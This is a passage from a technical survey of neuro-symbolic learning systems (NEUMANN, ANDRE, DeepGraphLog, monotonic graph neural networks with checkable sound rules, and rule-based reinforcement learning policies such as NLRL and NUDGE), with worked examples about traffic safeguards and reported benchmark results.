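1.0 : queue ← red_light, stop
```

If the camera network gives `red_light` a value of 0.8, two steps with the exact maximum produce these values:

| Node | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `red_light` | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| first clause | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| second clause | 0 | 0.8 × 0 = 0 | 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.58 |
| `stop` | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.72 |
| `queue` | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

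A third step changes nothing. ∂ILP's update formula would have raised `stop` to 0.92 in the second step, because it counts the same red light twice. The smooth maximum mostly avoids this. With γ = 0.01, two equal inputs of 0.72 give 0.727.

The value for `queue` is still not a probability. If the first rule works 90 per cent of the time when the light is red, the probability of a queue is 0.72, since a car stops for the light only when it is red. NEUMANN gets 0.58 because it multiplies by `red_light` twice. Shindo and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no link to the standard semantics of probabilistic logic programs.

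The NEUMANN paper compares NEUMANN with αILP, an earlier system by the same researchers that stores the program in large tables, as ∂ILP does. On two of ∂ILP's tasks, the two systems produced almost the same values at every step. One task had a single rule, that a number two above an even number is even. Starting from 0, five steps reached only 10, so NEUMANN, like ∂ILP, is limited by the number of steps it runs.

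### How much memory the graph saves

Shindo and colleagues prove that the graph's size grows with the number of atoms plus the number of ground clauses. For earlier systems, including ∂ILP, they give a size that grows with the product of these two numbers, which assumes a dense table with a row for every atom and a column for every ground clause. In the graph, a clause with n atoms in its body needs one node and n + 1 arrows.

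The bus-and-train rule from the previous section, `r(X,Y) ← p(X,Z), q(Z,Y)`, shows how much depends on this assumption. With 100 places, its three predicates have 30,000 ground atoms, and its three variables give a million ground clauses.

| Layout | Size |
|---|---|
| NEUMANN's graph | 1.03 million nodes, 3 million arrows |
| Dense table | 30 billion entries |
| ∂ILP's actual table | 6 million entries |

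∂ILP's table is so much smaller because it lists, for each atom, only the pairs of atoms that could justify it. The stated bound holds for ∂ILP but is about 5,000 times higher than the table's actual size. Storing each arrow of the graph as two node numbers also takes 6 million numbers, so NEUMANN saves almost nothing on this rule. NEUMANN can save more when some atoms have many possible justifications and others have few, because ∂ILP pads every row to the same length.

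NEUMANN also gives each rule its own weights, instead of using ∂ILP's weights for pairs of rules, which made the intermediate results so large. Weights for individual rules had not worked on ∂ILP's harder tasks. NEUMANN's learning experiments did not include tasks that require invented predicates, so they do not show whether it has overcome this problem.

Even a graph that grows linearly with the number of ground clauses can become too large. With 1,000 places, the bus-and-train rule has a billion ground clauses, and each additional variable would multiply that by 1,000.

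### Searching for rules

NEUMANN starts with a very general rule and makes it more specific, instead of listing every rule that a template allows. For example, it can add an atom to the body or replace a variable with a constant. The user supplies mode declarations, which specify the predicates that may appear and the kinds of arguments they take.

Suppose a picture counts as positive if it contains a red cube. The search starts with "the picture contains an object" and produces candidates such as "contains a red object" and "contains a blue object". NEUMANN gives all candidates the same weight, runs inference, and calculates how quickly the loss would fall as each candidate's weight increased. The loss would fall fastest for "contains a red object", and a later round can add the shape.

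One forward and one backward pass per batch of examples score all the candidates, whereas αILP needs a separate run for each. But the scores are only estimates. The smooth "or" passes most of the gradient to its largest input, so a good candidate can get a low score if another candidate derives the same atom more strongly.

NEUMANN adds random noise to the candidate rules' scores, selects some of the best, refines them and repeats. It then trains the weights of all the selected rules and prints those with the highest weights. The user sets the number of rules in the program. In the experiments, almost all the weight ended up on a few rules, so the printed program should be close to the one that runs.

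### Tests on images

The first test used Kandinsky patterns, artificial pictures of coloured shapes. Each pattern has a rule, such as "a red triangle is close to an object that is neither red nor a triangle". Each pattern had 20,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, half of them positive. NEUMANN and αILP used the same object detector as one of the neural baselines.

| Pattern | Image classifier | Detector and neural network | αILP | NEUMANN | NEUMANN's graph relative to αILP's table |
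|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | 50.0% | 99.0% | 100% | 100% | 12.4% |
| Two objects close together | 52.3% | 72.9% | 100% | 100% | 75.8% |
| Red triangle | 55.0% | 83.0% | 100% | 100% | 3.1% |
| Five objects in a line, with a matching pair | 50.6% | 80.2% | 100% | 100% | 3.1% |
| Seven objects in a line | not tested | not tested | out of memory | 100% | |

NEUMANN's saving over αILP varies from a quarter to 97 per cent. For seven objects, the researchers wrote the rule themselves because they only wanted to test whether the systems could run it. Seven objects can fill the seven places in this rule in 5,040 orders. The perfect scores are partly due to the vocabulary, since predicates such as `closeby` and `online` were available from the start and NEUMANN did not have to learn what a line is.

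CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated 3D scenes, is more relevant to safety because its training data are misleading. In one class, every scene has a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in training but can have other colours in the test. The image classifier's accuracy fell from 99.6 per cent in validation to 70.3 in the test. A neural model given extra feedback on its explanations reached 91.3 per cent. NEUMANN reached 97.4 per cent and αILP 97.5, with a rule that does not mention colour.

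Shindo and colleagues attribute this to starting with a short search and extending it only as validation accuracy requires, which favours general rules. This preference helped because the correct rule was simpler than the misleading one, but it would not help where the simpler rule is wrong, as in the recordings where every pedestrian crosses at a red light.

A third test, Behind the Scenes, used questions about changes that the picture does not show, such as "What colour is the second object from the left after deleting the grey one?" NEUMANN first learned the operations "member", "delete" and "sort" from pictures of their inputs and outputs, with perfect test accuracy. For "sort", it had predicates for permutations and for comparing two objects, and it learned to recognise a sorted list before it learned to sort.

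It then answered 40,000 questions about scenes with up to three objects with 98.3 to 99 per cent accuracy, while αILP ran out of memory. The task required 149,162 ground atoms and 1,103,954 ground clauses. However, people had written the rules for answering the questions.

NEUMANN was also faster than two other neuro-symbolic systems. DeepProbLog, which calculates exact probabilities, did not finish a fifth of the pictures of five objects in a line within 1,000 seconds. FFNSL, which learns rules with a system from the same family as ILASP3, exceeded its 5,000-second limit when given more than a tenth of the training data. NEUMANN processes many pictures at once on a graphics processor, whereas the other two do their logical inference on ordinary processors. But FFNSL had high accuracy with only 1 per cent of the data, while NEUMANN's accuracy on the shape patterns varied widely with so few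 examples. FFNSL may therefore be the better choice when labelled examples are scarce.

Shindo and colleagues accept the finding by Law and colleagues that a purely symbolic learner can handle wrong labels. They instead argue for gradients on the grounds that they make learning fast and connect easily to neural networks. NEUMANN does not yet make full use of that connection, since it does not train the perception network together with the rules.

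### ANDRE: rules without templates

ANDRE (Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) learns rules without templates or a search through candidate rules. It starts with a list of atoms that could appear in a rule's body. For each atom in each rule, it learns three weights that sum to 1, one for including the atom, one for including its negation and one for leaving it out. With nine possible atoms, each rule has 3⁹ = 19,683 possible bodies. Terms in the loss penalise malformed rules, such as a rule whose body lacks a variable from the head.

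ANDRE replaces the product with an operation based on attention, the weighting method used in language models. "And" becomes a weighted average in which smaller values get much more weight. For 0.6 and 0.8, about 98 per cent of the weight goes to 0.6, and the result is 0.604. "Or" gives more weight to larger values. Sharifi and colleagues chose this because products shrink as rules get longer. The product of ten atoms with values of 0.9 is only 0.35, and the gradients shrink too.

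ANDRE found correct rules for all ten classical tasks in the comparison, including "grandparent" and "connected". But the researchers chose the possible atoms for each task, and for "predecessor" they listed only `successor(X2,X1)`, which is the answer. The training data must also give a truth value for every listed atom, so ANDRE cannot invent helper predicates as ∂ILP does.

The larger tests used existing collections of facts. A preparation step turned each collection into a table. Each row gives the truth values of the possible atoms for one choice of objects.

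| Dataset | Objects | Relations | Facts | Training rows | ANDRE's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries (easiest version) | 252 | 2 | 1,110 | 1,812,378 | 100% |
| Nations | 14 | 56 | 2,364 | 36,496 | 89–99% |
| UMLS (medical concepts) | 135 | 49 | 5,598 | 715,609 | 95–99% |
| UW-CSE (a university department) | 1,209 | 15 | 2,675 | 3,861,667 | 95% |
| Alzheimers-amine (drug molecules) | 147 | 32 | 980 | 46,337 | 97% |

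These accuracies are weak evidence that the rules are right. One rule for Countries is that a place lies in another if the two have a common neighbour. This rule implies that Belgium lies in Switzerland, because both border France, yet its validation accuracy is 99.3 per cent. Most rows are probably negative, so a rule that hardly ever applies can have a high accuracy. Five different rules for "interacts with" in UMLS all have a validation accuracy of exactly 87.44 per cent, as they would if none of them ever applied. Printing the rules is useful because a reader can immediately reject one like the Countries rule.

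For the noise tests, Sharifi and colleagues generated data from three known rules and flipped 5 to 45 per cent of the labels. ANDRE recovered the correct rule in 9 of 14 settings, while DFORL, the only competitor in this test, recovered it in one:

| Target | Examples | Noise levels at which ANDRE found the rule | Levels at which it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, two atoms | 200 | 10, 20, 25% | 30% |
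| Two rules | 500 | 5, 15, 25% | 35, 45% |
| Three rules | 1,000 | 5, 10, 15% | 20, 25% |

The way the data were labelled favours ANDRE. In the paper's labelling example, an atom counts as true if its value is above 0.5, so two atoms with values of 0.6 and 0.8 make "and" true. Their minimum, 0.6, is also above 0.5, but their product, 0.48, is below it. DFORL uses products, so part of its deficit comes from the labelling method. If the values were probabilities of independent events, 0.48 would be the correct probability that both are true. The tests also used only rules without variables and left out ILASP3, which had already coped with wrong labels.

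Sharifi and colleagues say that ANDRE is designed for fairly shallow rules and that turning relations into a table may lose some of their structure. ANDRE also omits an atom from the printed rules if its three shares are too evenly spread, based on a threshold that the researchers loosen for noisy data. The omitted atom still affects the trained network, so the printed program can still differ from the one that runs.

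### DeepGraphLog: graph networks inside a logic program

NEUMANN runs a logic program as message passing. In *DEEPGRAPHLOG for Layered Neurosymbolic AI*, Kikaj, Marra and colleagues (2025) instead place ordinary graph neural networks inside a program, so that rules can process one network's outputs and pass the result to another network.

Their language extends ProbLog, in which facts can have probabilities:

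```
0.7::on(a,b).   0.4::next_to(a,c).   0.5::light(a).
```

ProbLog treats these facts as independent. Each combination of true and false facts is a possible world, and ProbLog finds the probability of a conclusion by weighted model counting over these worlds.

DeepProbLog can take the probabilities of such facts from neural networks, but still treats the facts as independent. DeepGraphLog adds facts whose probability comes from a graph network and depends on the other facts:

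```
gnn(m_move, [on(a,b), next_to(a,c)], [a]) :: move(a).
```

The network `m_move` estimates whether block a can move, and its input is the graph of the facts that are true in each world. Suppose it gives these answers:

| True facts in the graph | Probability of the graph | Network's value for `move(a)` |
|---|---|---|
| `on(a,b)` and `next_to(a,c)` | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| only `on(a,b)` | 0.42 | 0.8 |
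| only `next_to(a,c)` | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| neither | 0.18 | 0.1 |

The probability of `move(a)` is the weighted sum, 0.69. If a legal move also requires the block to be light, the probability halves to about 0.35.

Unlike NEUMANN's values, these are real probabilities, but they take a lot of computation. The network's answer can change from world to world, so DeepGraphLog cannot compile the program into a circuit and has to go through the worlds one by one. This soon becomes impractical as the number of uncertain facts grows. Kikaj and colleagues expect the number of uncertain connections to stay small in many applications and leave faster methods to future work.

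They describe their four small experiments as a proof of concept. In the one closest to a safeguard, the system had to decide whether a single move could produce a valid tower of blocks. One graph network proposes moves, a rule removes every move onto a glass block, and a second network judges the result:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One graph network | 66.0% |
| Two graph networks without the rule | 75.4% |
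| Two graph networks with the rule | 100% |

The rule applies to every move the first network proposes, so no move onto a block marked as glass can reach the second network. The rule relies on correct facts about which blocks are glass, and the second network can still make errors.

In another experiment, the system learned "father" and "mother" from a family tree, using rules that connected the relations and labels only for "grandfather". The F1 score for "father" was 98.3, against 40.8 for a graph network alone. (The paper's text gives 98.9 and 23.0.) This comparison mainly shows the value of the rules, because the network alone had neither the rules nor any labels for "father".

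The other two experiments used rules about cycles to distinguish graphs that a standard graph network cannot tell apart. DeepGraphLog learned which cycles mattered for each class, but the researchers supplied the list of cycles to consider.

### What people still have to supply

Since ∂ILP, the programs that such systems can run have grown much more clearly than the programs they can learn. NEUMANN's run with over a million ground clauses used hand-written rules. The four shape patterns whose rules it learned averaged only 131 ground atoms and 288 ground clauses. ANDRE trained on millions of rows, but only after a preparation step had reduced the relations to a table. It recovered simple rules even when a quarter of the labels were wrong, but those rules had no variables.

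Running large hand-written programs is useful in itself. A team that already has traffic rules could run them on a graphics processor and pass gradients through them to a perception network. Researchers have also built game-playing agents on the same kind of reasoner.

A team that wants to learn its rules has to prepare much more:

| System | What people supply for learning |
|---|---|
| ∂ILP | rule templates, background facts, number of inference steps |
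| NEUMANN | starting rules, mode declarations, number of rules, nesting limit, a separately trained perception network |
| ANDRE | possible body atoms with their variables, a truth value for each in every row, thresholds |
| DeepGraphLog | the rules or candidate patterns, the facts that each graph network receives |

The choice of predicates matters most for a safeguard, because none of these systems can make up for a missing observation. If the car has no predicate or detector for pedestrians, ANDRE's list will not contain `pedestrian` and NEUMANN's search will never add it to a rule. ∂ILP can invent predicates, but only by combining the facts it already has.

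## Graph neural networks whose predictions follow provable rules

NEUMANN's graph encodes rules that a person wrote or a search found. Most graph neural networks learn to complete a knowledge graph without being given rules, so an engineer who wants to rely on one must work out after training which rules its predictions follow. Test accuracy is not enough to establish this, because a safeguard's rules must hold on every input, including street layouts missing from the test set.

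A rule is sound for a network if the network predicts the rule's head on every set of facts in which the body holds. Take this rule:

```
stop(C) ← faces(C,S), red(S)
```

If the rule is sound, the network predicts `stop` for every car that faces a red signal, whatever else is on the street. It may predict `stop` for other cars too. There are infinitely many possible streets, so nobody can establish soundness by trying them all. *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2022) introduced monotonic graph networks, a family of networks for which a few runs on tiny graphs are enough to check a rule.

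### Checking a rule on its own body

The 2022 networks take the maximum over a node's neighbours. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, extended the method to networks that add the neighbours up. Each layer is a special case of the general graph network equations:

```
new v = σ( A·v + sum over arrow types c of B_c · agg{neighbours of v along c} + b )
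```

The vector v has one entry per property. Each entry starts at 1 if the facts include that property of the node and at 0 otherwise. After the last layer, the network predicts every property whose entry reaches a threshold. The tables A and B_c must contain no negative weights. The aggregation `agg` is a maximum or a sum. The function σ must never fall when its input rises, and a common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The constants b may be negative because they do not depend on the facts.

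Under these conditions, adding facts never lowers the entries, so it never removes a prediction, just as in forward chaining.

Here is a one-layer network for `stop` with a threshold of 1:

```
value = 0.5 × wet(C) + 1.2 × (number of red signals C faces)
                     + 0.6 × (number of amber signals C faces)
```

To check a rule, an engineer replaces its variables with made-up objects, gives the network only the resulting body, and looks at whether it predicts the head:

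| Body of the rule for `stop(C)` | Lowest value | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| C faces S, S is red | 1.2 | yes |
| C is on a wet road and faces S, S is amber | 1.1 | yes |
| C faces S, S is amber | 0.6 | no |
| C faces S and T, both are amber | 0.6 | no |
| C faces S and T, both are amber, S ≠ T | 1.2 | yes |

The fourth rule fails because S and T may be the same signal, which the network counts only once. The check has to try every way the variables can refer to the same object, even impossible cases such as the car and the signal being one object. A rule with four variables needs at most 4⁴ = 256 runs.

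These runs cover every possible street. Any street where the body holds contains a copy of one of the tested graphs. The network's predictions do not depend on the objects' names, so it predicts `stop` on that copy. The other facts on the street cannot remove that prediction.

The last step fails if even one weight is negative. Suppose cars in the recordings that faced both a red and a green signal usually kept moving, and the network learned a weight of −0.5 for each green signal. The body of the red-light rule still gives 1.2, so the rule passes the check. But a car that faces one red and one green signal gets 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, and the network no longer predicts `stop`.

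### The equivalent Datalog program

Without the negative weight, the example network predicts `stop` exactly when at least one of the three sound rules in the table applies. In the 2023 paper, Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that every monotonic network with maximum or sum aggregation likewise has an equivalent Datalog program. Running the network on any set of facts gives the same result as applying every rule of the program once.

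This is surprising for sums, because a rule mentions a fixed number of objects while a sum can include any number of neighbours. The proof shows that only a limited number of neighbours can affect the outcome. In the example, the smallest weight is 0.5 and the threshold is 1, so two neighbours with any given property are always enough to decide the outcome. Working backwards from the threshold gives such a limit for each layer of a deeper network.

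Each rule in the program has a tree-shaped body that starts at the object in the head and branches outwards along the arrows, by at most as many steps as the network has layers. A two-layer network therefore cannot compute `connected` from the background section, because `connected` may need any number of steps. Networks that use only the maximum cannot count, so their programs need no conditions such as S ≠ T.

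The researchers also prove the converse for networks that use the maximum. For every program of tree-shaped rules without inequalities, some monotonic network computes exactly the same predictions. The network they construct can be enormous. With three properties, one type of arrow, and rules two steps deep that branch into at most four and then two, the upper bound on layer width is 8²⁴, or about 5 × 10²¹.

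Extracting the program is also impractical so far. The theorem's procedure lists every tree-shaped rule up to a certain size and keeps the sound ones. If the example network has five properties (wet, red, amber, green and stop), the list includes rules whose bodies have up to ten signals, although three short rules are enough. Tena Cucala and colleagues show that the procedure always finishes, but they leave a usable version to future work. Checking a rule that someone has already written is much easier.

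The network described so far predicts only properties of single objects. To predict missing arrows, the researchers add a node for each pair of objects that some known fact already connects, and turn relations into properties of the pair. For example, `controls(signal1, lane2)` becomes a property of the node for (`signal1`, `lane2`). The network therefore cannot link objects that no fact mentions together. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) extends the rule check to another common design, in which a scoring function rates each possible arrow from the vectors of its two ends. The scoring function must also be monotonic, and some popular ones can be made so by using only non-negative parameters.

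### Accurate networks without sound rules

In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary networks learn sound rules without being forced to. They studied the relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN), a standard design for knowledge graphs. Their version adds up the vectors of neighbouring nodes and allows both positive and negative weights.

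The researchers took existing knowledge graphs and added the consequences of known rules. Some graphs used simple patterns, such as "if R(x,y) then S(x,y)", or symmetry, "if R(x,y) then R(y,x)". Others also included rules with an exception, such as "if R(x,y), and S(y,z) does not hold, then T(x,y)". For comparison, the researchers trained a second network, setting every negative weight to zero after each training step.

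| Data | Accuracy, R-GCN | Accuracy, non-negative | Added rules that are sound, R-GCN | Added rules that are sound, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, simple rules | 98.87% | 98.75% | 0% | 100% |
| WordNet, symmetry | 98.95% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Freebase, simple rules | 92.21% | 97.47% | 0% | 54% |
| Freebase, symmetry | 94.03% | 98.11% | 0% | 91% |
| WordNet, simple rules and exceptions | 89.0% | 66.9% | 0% | 52% |

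(The last row counts only the added rules without exceptions.)

The R-GCN has no sound rules, including rules that nobody added. To prove this, Morris and colleagues looked for a chain of arrows along which some pattern of facts lowers an output. Given such a chain, enough copies of the pattern can push the output below any threshold, so no rule for that output is sound. They found such a chain for every output with a thousand random samples per network.

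The non-negative network performs well when the data follow rules without exceptions, but it cannot learn that a new fact sometimes cancels a conclusion. This lowers its accuracy on the mixed data by 22 percentage points. As a compromise, Morris and colleagues also tried setting only the smallest weights to zero, until more than half of the outputs were monotonic. An output can be monotonic despite negative weights if those weights cannot affect it, or if two in a row cancel out. On the mixed data, 30 per cent of the simple rules were then sound and accuracy was 69.6 per cent, so most of the loss in accuracy remained.

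Morris and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is a doubtful measure for such models. This is fair if the aim is proof, but the R-GCN result does not show that the network often violates the added rules. A sound rule must hold on every possible graph. If the car network had a weight of 5 for a red signal and −0.5 for a green one, it would take nine green signals to cancel the red one. On streets where no car faces more than four signals, the lowest value with a red signal is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, so the rule always holds there, although it is unsound. The proof for the R-GCN also allows graphs that the encoding of pairs might never produce. They name relaxed definitions of soundness as future work, and these would be more useful for a safeguard with known operating conditions.

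### Networks that average their neighbours

Many graph networks take the mean of a node's neighbours, which keeps training stable. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, studied which rules can be sound for these networks when all weights are non-negative.

A mean can fall when facts are added, even without negative weights. If the car network multiplies the share of red signals by 1.2, one red signal gives 1.2, but one red and one green give 0.6. Among a thousand other signals, the red one adds almost nothing to the result. Morris and Horrocks use this dilution to prove that a sound rule without negation can depend only on a node's own properties and on whether the node has any arrow of a certain type, not on the properties of its neighbours.

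For the car, this means that `stop(C) ← faces(C,S), red(S)` can be sound only if `stop(C) ← faces(C,S)` is sound too. A mean network that provably stops at every red signal must therefore stop at every signal of any colour. (The result assumes that a value exactly at the threshold counts as a prediction. If the value had to exceed the threshold, and the threshold were 0, a single red signal among a million could still be enough.)

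The restriction makes checking simple. Each rule requires only one run of the network, on a graph with one node for the head and one neighbour. There are also only finitely many rules of the permitted form, and Morris and Horrocks checked all 360,448 of them for the WordNet data.

They also measured what non-negative weights cost, averaged over five training runs:

| Data | Accuracy, any weights | Accuracy, non-negative | Sound rules found |
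|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM (a simulated university) | 97.1% | 91.5% | 11.6 |
| WordNet, simple rules | 99.5% | 99.8% | 22.6 |
| WordNet, symmetry | 99.4% | 100% | 0.4 |
| WordNet, simple rules and exceptions | 86.2% | 71.6% | 53.6 |
| FB237v1 (general knowledge) | 68.7% | 71.8% | 136 |
| WN18RRv1 (relations between words) | 93.7% | 95.5% | 0 |
| NELLv1 (facts from web pages) | 75.2% | 93.4% | 1 |

The restriction raised accuracy on all three standard benchmarks in the last rows. The large gain on NELLv1 may be partly due to how the researchers set the threshold. Accuracy rose similarly in the 2024 experiments, from 60.4 to 91.9 per cent, which Morris and colleagues attributed to having few usable validation examples for choosing the threshold. On data with exceptions, the restriction lowered accuracy as clearly with means as it did with sums.

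The network for the symmetry data is 100 per cent accurate but has almost no sound rules. Morris and Horrocks attribute this to the narrow form that sound rules must have, which excludes symmetry. But in the encoding of pairs, the node for (a,b) has exactly one arrow of the type that leads to (b,a), so the mean is just that one value, and adding facts cannot dilute it. Despite the low count of sound rules in the table, a mean network could therefore follow the symmetry rule on every graph that the encoding can produce, even though the rule fails on arbitrary graphs.

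The sound rules also revealed faults that the accuracy figures did not show. One network trained on the university data labelled everything a publication. No arrows lead to publications in these data, so the network presumably had to identify them from its constant b alone. Once b is high enough to reach the threshold, every other node reaches it too, because non-negative weights cannot lower a node's score. Other sound rules labelled everyone who advises a student an associate professor or, in a separate rule, an assistant professor. On FB237v1, the networks had an average of 29 rules with empty bodies, each of which assigns a relation to every pair of objects in the encoding.

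Morris and Horrocks can also explain each prediction with a sound rule that fully describes the node's surroundings, including the exact number of neighbours, so no unlisted neighbour can dilute the mean. On the university data, these rules averaged 25 conditions, which is too many for a quick review, but one of the simple rules was enough for all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions. Morris and Horrocks suggest that networks using a maximum or a sum may be better when someone needs provable soundness, and such networks are clearly better for the red-light rule.

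### What no check can settle

There are some rules that no such network can express. According to Tena Cucala and colleagues, Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that anything a graph network computes that can be expressed in first-order logic can also be expressed in a much smaller logic called ALCQ. ALCQ formulas can combine a node's properties with "and", "or" and "not", and can state how many neighbours of a certain kind it has, as in "faces at least two signals that are amber". They cannot express the condition that two branches meet again at the same object.

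Suppose car C must give way if it is near a car D and both face the same signal. A graph network cannot distinguish this from a situation in which D faces a different signal that looks the same. A monotonic network can still satisfy the rule, but only by making C give way in both situations. A designer who needs the exact rule has to add information to the graph, such as an arrow between cars that face the same signal.

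Morris and Horrocks show that some mean networks compute functions that first-order logic cannot express. Their example is a mean network with a threshold of one half, which can test whether at least half of a node's neighbours have a property.

Verification can be impossible when a network's weights are unrestricted. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2022), by Sälzer and Lange, proves that no algorithm can correctly answer certain questions about the possible outputs of networks that classify whole graphs of unlimited size. An algorithm does exist for networks that classify single nodes, if the number of neighbours is limited. For some kinds of requirement between these two cases, it is still unknown whether one exists.

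Limiting the number of neighbours makes the problem solvable because a two-layer network uses only the facts within two steps of a node. If each node has at most four neighbours and every property is true or false, there are finitely many combinations of these facts, and a program could try them all. In principle, an engineer could verify even an ordinary R-GCN this way on all streets where no car faces more than four signals. But the number of combinations grows so fast that this would work only for very small networks.

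### The size of the checked networks

All the networks in the 2024 and 2025 experiments have two layers, and the hidden layer is twice as wide as the input. With the four arrow types of the pair encoding, a network has about 2,450 parameters for the 11 relations of the WordNet data and about 1.1 million for the 237 relations of the full Freebase dataset. The knowledge graphs used in the rule experiments contain roughly 41,000 objects (WordNet) and 14,500 objects (Freebase).

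The size of the knowledge graph hardly matters for checking a rule, since the network runs only on the rule's body. The main limit is the number of candidate rules. On the Freebase data, Morris and colleagues could search only rules with a single body atom, and Morris and Horrocks also stopped at one. A team that writes its own safety requirements avoids this search because it needs to check only those rules.

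### Sound rules as requirements

Engineers could use the check as an acceptance test. They write down the rules for `stop`, train a monotonic network, and run it on the body of each rule. If a rule fails, the check produces a situation in which the network should predict `stop` but doesn't, which they can add to the training data. If all the rules pass, the network will predict `stop` whenever one of them applies to the facts it receives.

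The wording of the requirement matters because a monotonic network can satisfy the rule "predict `stop` at a red signal", but can satisfy the prohibition "never predict `may_drive` at a red signal" only by never letting any car drive. Suppose it predicts `may_drive(car1)` on a street without signals. If someone adds a red signal in front of `car1`, the prediction remains, because new facts never remove a prediction. The team therefore has to train the network to predict the duty to stop and let the car drive only when that prediction is absent.

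When requirements are already written as rules, the team can use a simpler method: run the rules alongside any network and stop the car whenever either predicts `stop`. This gives the same guarantee without restricting the weights, and the network can still learn exceptions for its other predictions. The check is more useful for finding unwanted rules, such as the one that labels everything a publication.

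## Game-playing agents whose policies are weighted rules

A monotonic graph network gives one answer per street, whereas a game-playing agent acts repeatedly, often thousands of times in a game, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. The agent's policy is the function that gives each action a probability in the current state. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from rewards and penalties instead of labelled correct actions. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. This only requires the policy to be differentiable, so a differentiable logic program can replace the usual neural network.

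### ∂ILP as a policy

In *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (NLRL), Jiang and Luo (2019) trained a modified ∂ILP as a policy. In one task the agent stacks four blocks into a single column. Hand-written code turns the state into atoms such as `on(a,b)` and `top(a)`, and the rules derive a value for each action atom, such as `move(a,b)`.

If the action values add up to less than 1, the agent spreads the remainder evenly over all actions. With 25 possible moves, a move with a value of 0.9 gets a probability of 0.904, and the other 24 share the remaining 0.096. The agent can avoid these random moves only by raising its rule weights towards 1. Jiang and Luo found this way of assigning probabilities crucial for readable rules, because with ordinary rescaling a rule only needs a higher weight than competing rules.

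The learned stacking policy has five rules, four of them for invented predicates. Together they move a free block from the floor onto a column that is at least two blocks high. No rule applies when every block is on the floor, which is how each training game starts, so the agent moves at random until it happens to make a column. Anyone who reads the rules can find this gap, and Jiang and Luo point it out.

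They then changed the tasks without retraining:

| Test | NLRL | Neural network | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstacking four blocks, as in training | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Top two blocks swapped | 0.936 | −0.940 | 0.940 |
| Seven blocks | 0.868 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Windy cliff, start at top left | 0.726 | 0.836 | 0.837 |
| Windy cliff, larger field | 0.506 | −1.161 | 0.716 |

The network had never seen more than four blocks, so its failure with seven is less informative than its failure after two blocks were swapped. On the windy cliff, where wind sometimes pushes the agent downwards, the network did better from all three new starting points and worse on both larger fields. The wind had probably carried it through much of the original field during training.

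### NUDGE: rules taken from a neural agent

NLRL generates its candidate rules from templates, and the number of candidates grows rapidly as objects and relations are added. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) introduced NUDGE, which uses a trained neural agent to narrow the search.

The agent starts from a list of objects with their types and positions. An object detector could extract this list from the image, but in the experiments the game software supplied it. Differentiable functions then compute the value of each atom, such as `closeby(obj1,obj2)`, which depends on the distance between the two objects.

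As in NEUMANN, the search starts with a general rule for each action, such as "jump if there is an enemy", and refines it step by step. NUDGE scores each candidate rule by treating it as a complete policy and comparing its action probabilities with the neural agent's over a set of recorded states. It divides the result by how often the rule's conditions hold, since very general rules would otherwise score highest.

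Reinforcement learning then sets the weights W. A separate neural network, the critic, estimates the future reward v(s) from each state s:

```
surprise:  δ = reward + γ·v(next state) − v(state)
weights:   W ← W + δ · gradient of log(probability of the action taken)
```

Suppose the critic's value for the current state is 2.0, the action brings no immediate reward, and the next state's value is 2.5. With γ = 0.99, the temporal-difference error is 0.99 × 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.475. Because the error is positive, training increases the weights of the rules that led to that action.

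In the game GetOut, the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. NUDGE learned these rules (the conditions that give each object's type are left out here):

```
0.574 : jump              ← closeby(agent, enemy)
0.315 : left_go_get_key   ← not_have_key, on_right(agent, key)
0.296 : left_go_to_door   ← have_key, on_left(door, agent)
0.291 : right_go_get_key  ← not_have_key, on_left(agent, key)
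0.562 : right_go_to_door  ← have_key, on_left(agent, door)
```

Suppose the agent has no key, and the key is to its right, so that `on_left(agent, key)` is 0.9 and `on_right(agent, key)` is 0.1. The printed weights give these scores:

| Rule | Enemy far away (`closeby` = 0.2) | Enemy near (`closeby` = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| `jump` | 0.574 × 0.2 = 0.11 | 0.574 × 0.9 = 0.52 |
| `right_go_get_key` | 0.291 × 0.9 = 0.26 | 0.26 |
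| `left_go_get_key` | 0.315 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.03 |
| both door rules | 0 | 0 |

The agent takes the action with the highest score, so it walks right until `closeby` passes about 0.46 and then jumps. NUDGE also converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax, but because the scores lie between 0 and 1, the probabilities are almost even. When the enemy is far away, "right" has a probability of 29 per cent and "jump" 25 per cent. The researchers used a strategy that normally takes the top action but acts at random in a share of steps that falls to 2 per cent.

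The version of NUDGE that keeps one rule per action predicate has five rules for GetOut, six for 3Fishes (eat smaller fish, avoid bigger ones) and eight for Loot (match keys to chests). Compared with a neural agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, NUDGE scored higher on 3Fishes, was steadier on GetOut and learned faster on Loot. On two Atari games it matched or beat DQN, an older neural method, but an expert supervised the rules for those games.

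Delfosse and colleagues also tested the trained agents on altered games:

| Altered game | Random | Neural PPO | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GetOut with five enemies and a larger world | −22.5 | −20.9 | 3.6 |
| Loot with new colours | 0.56 | 0.83 | 5.63 |
| 3Fishes with colour instead of size | −0.64 | −0.37 | 3.26 |

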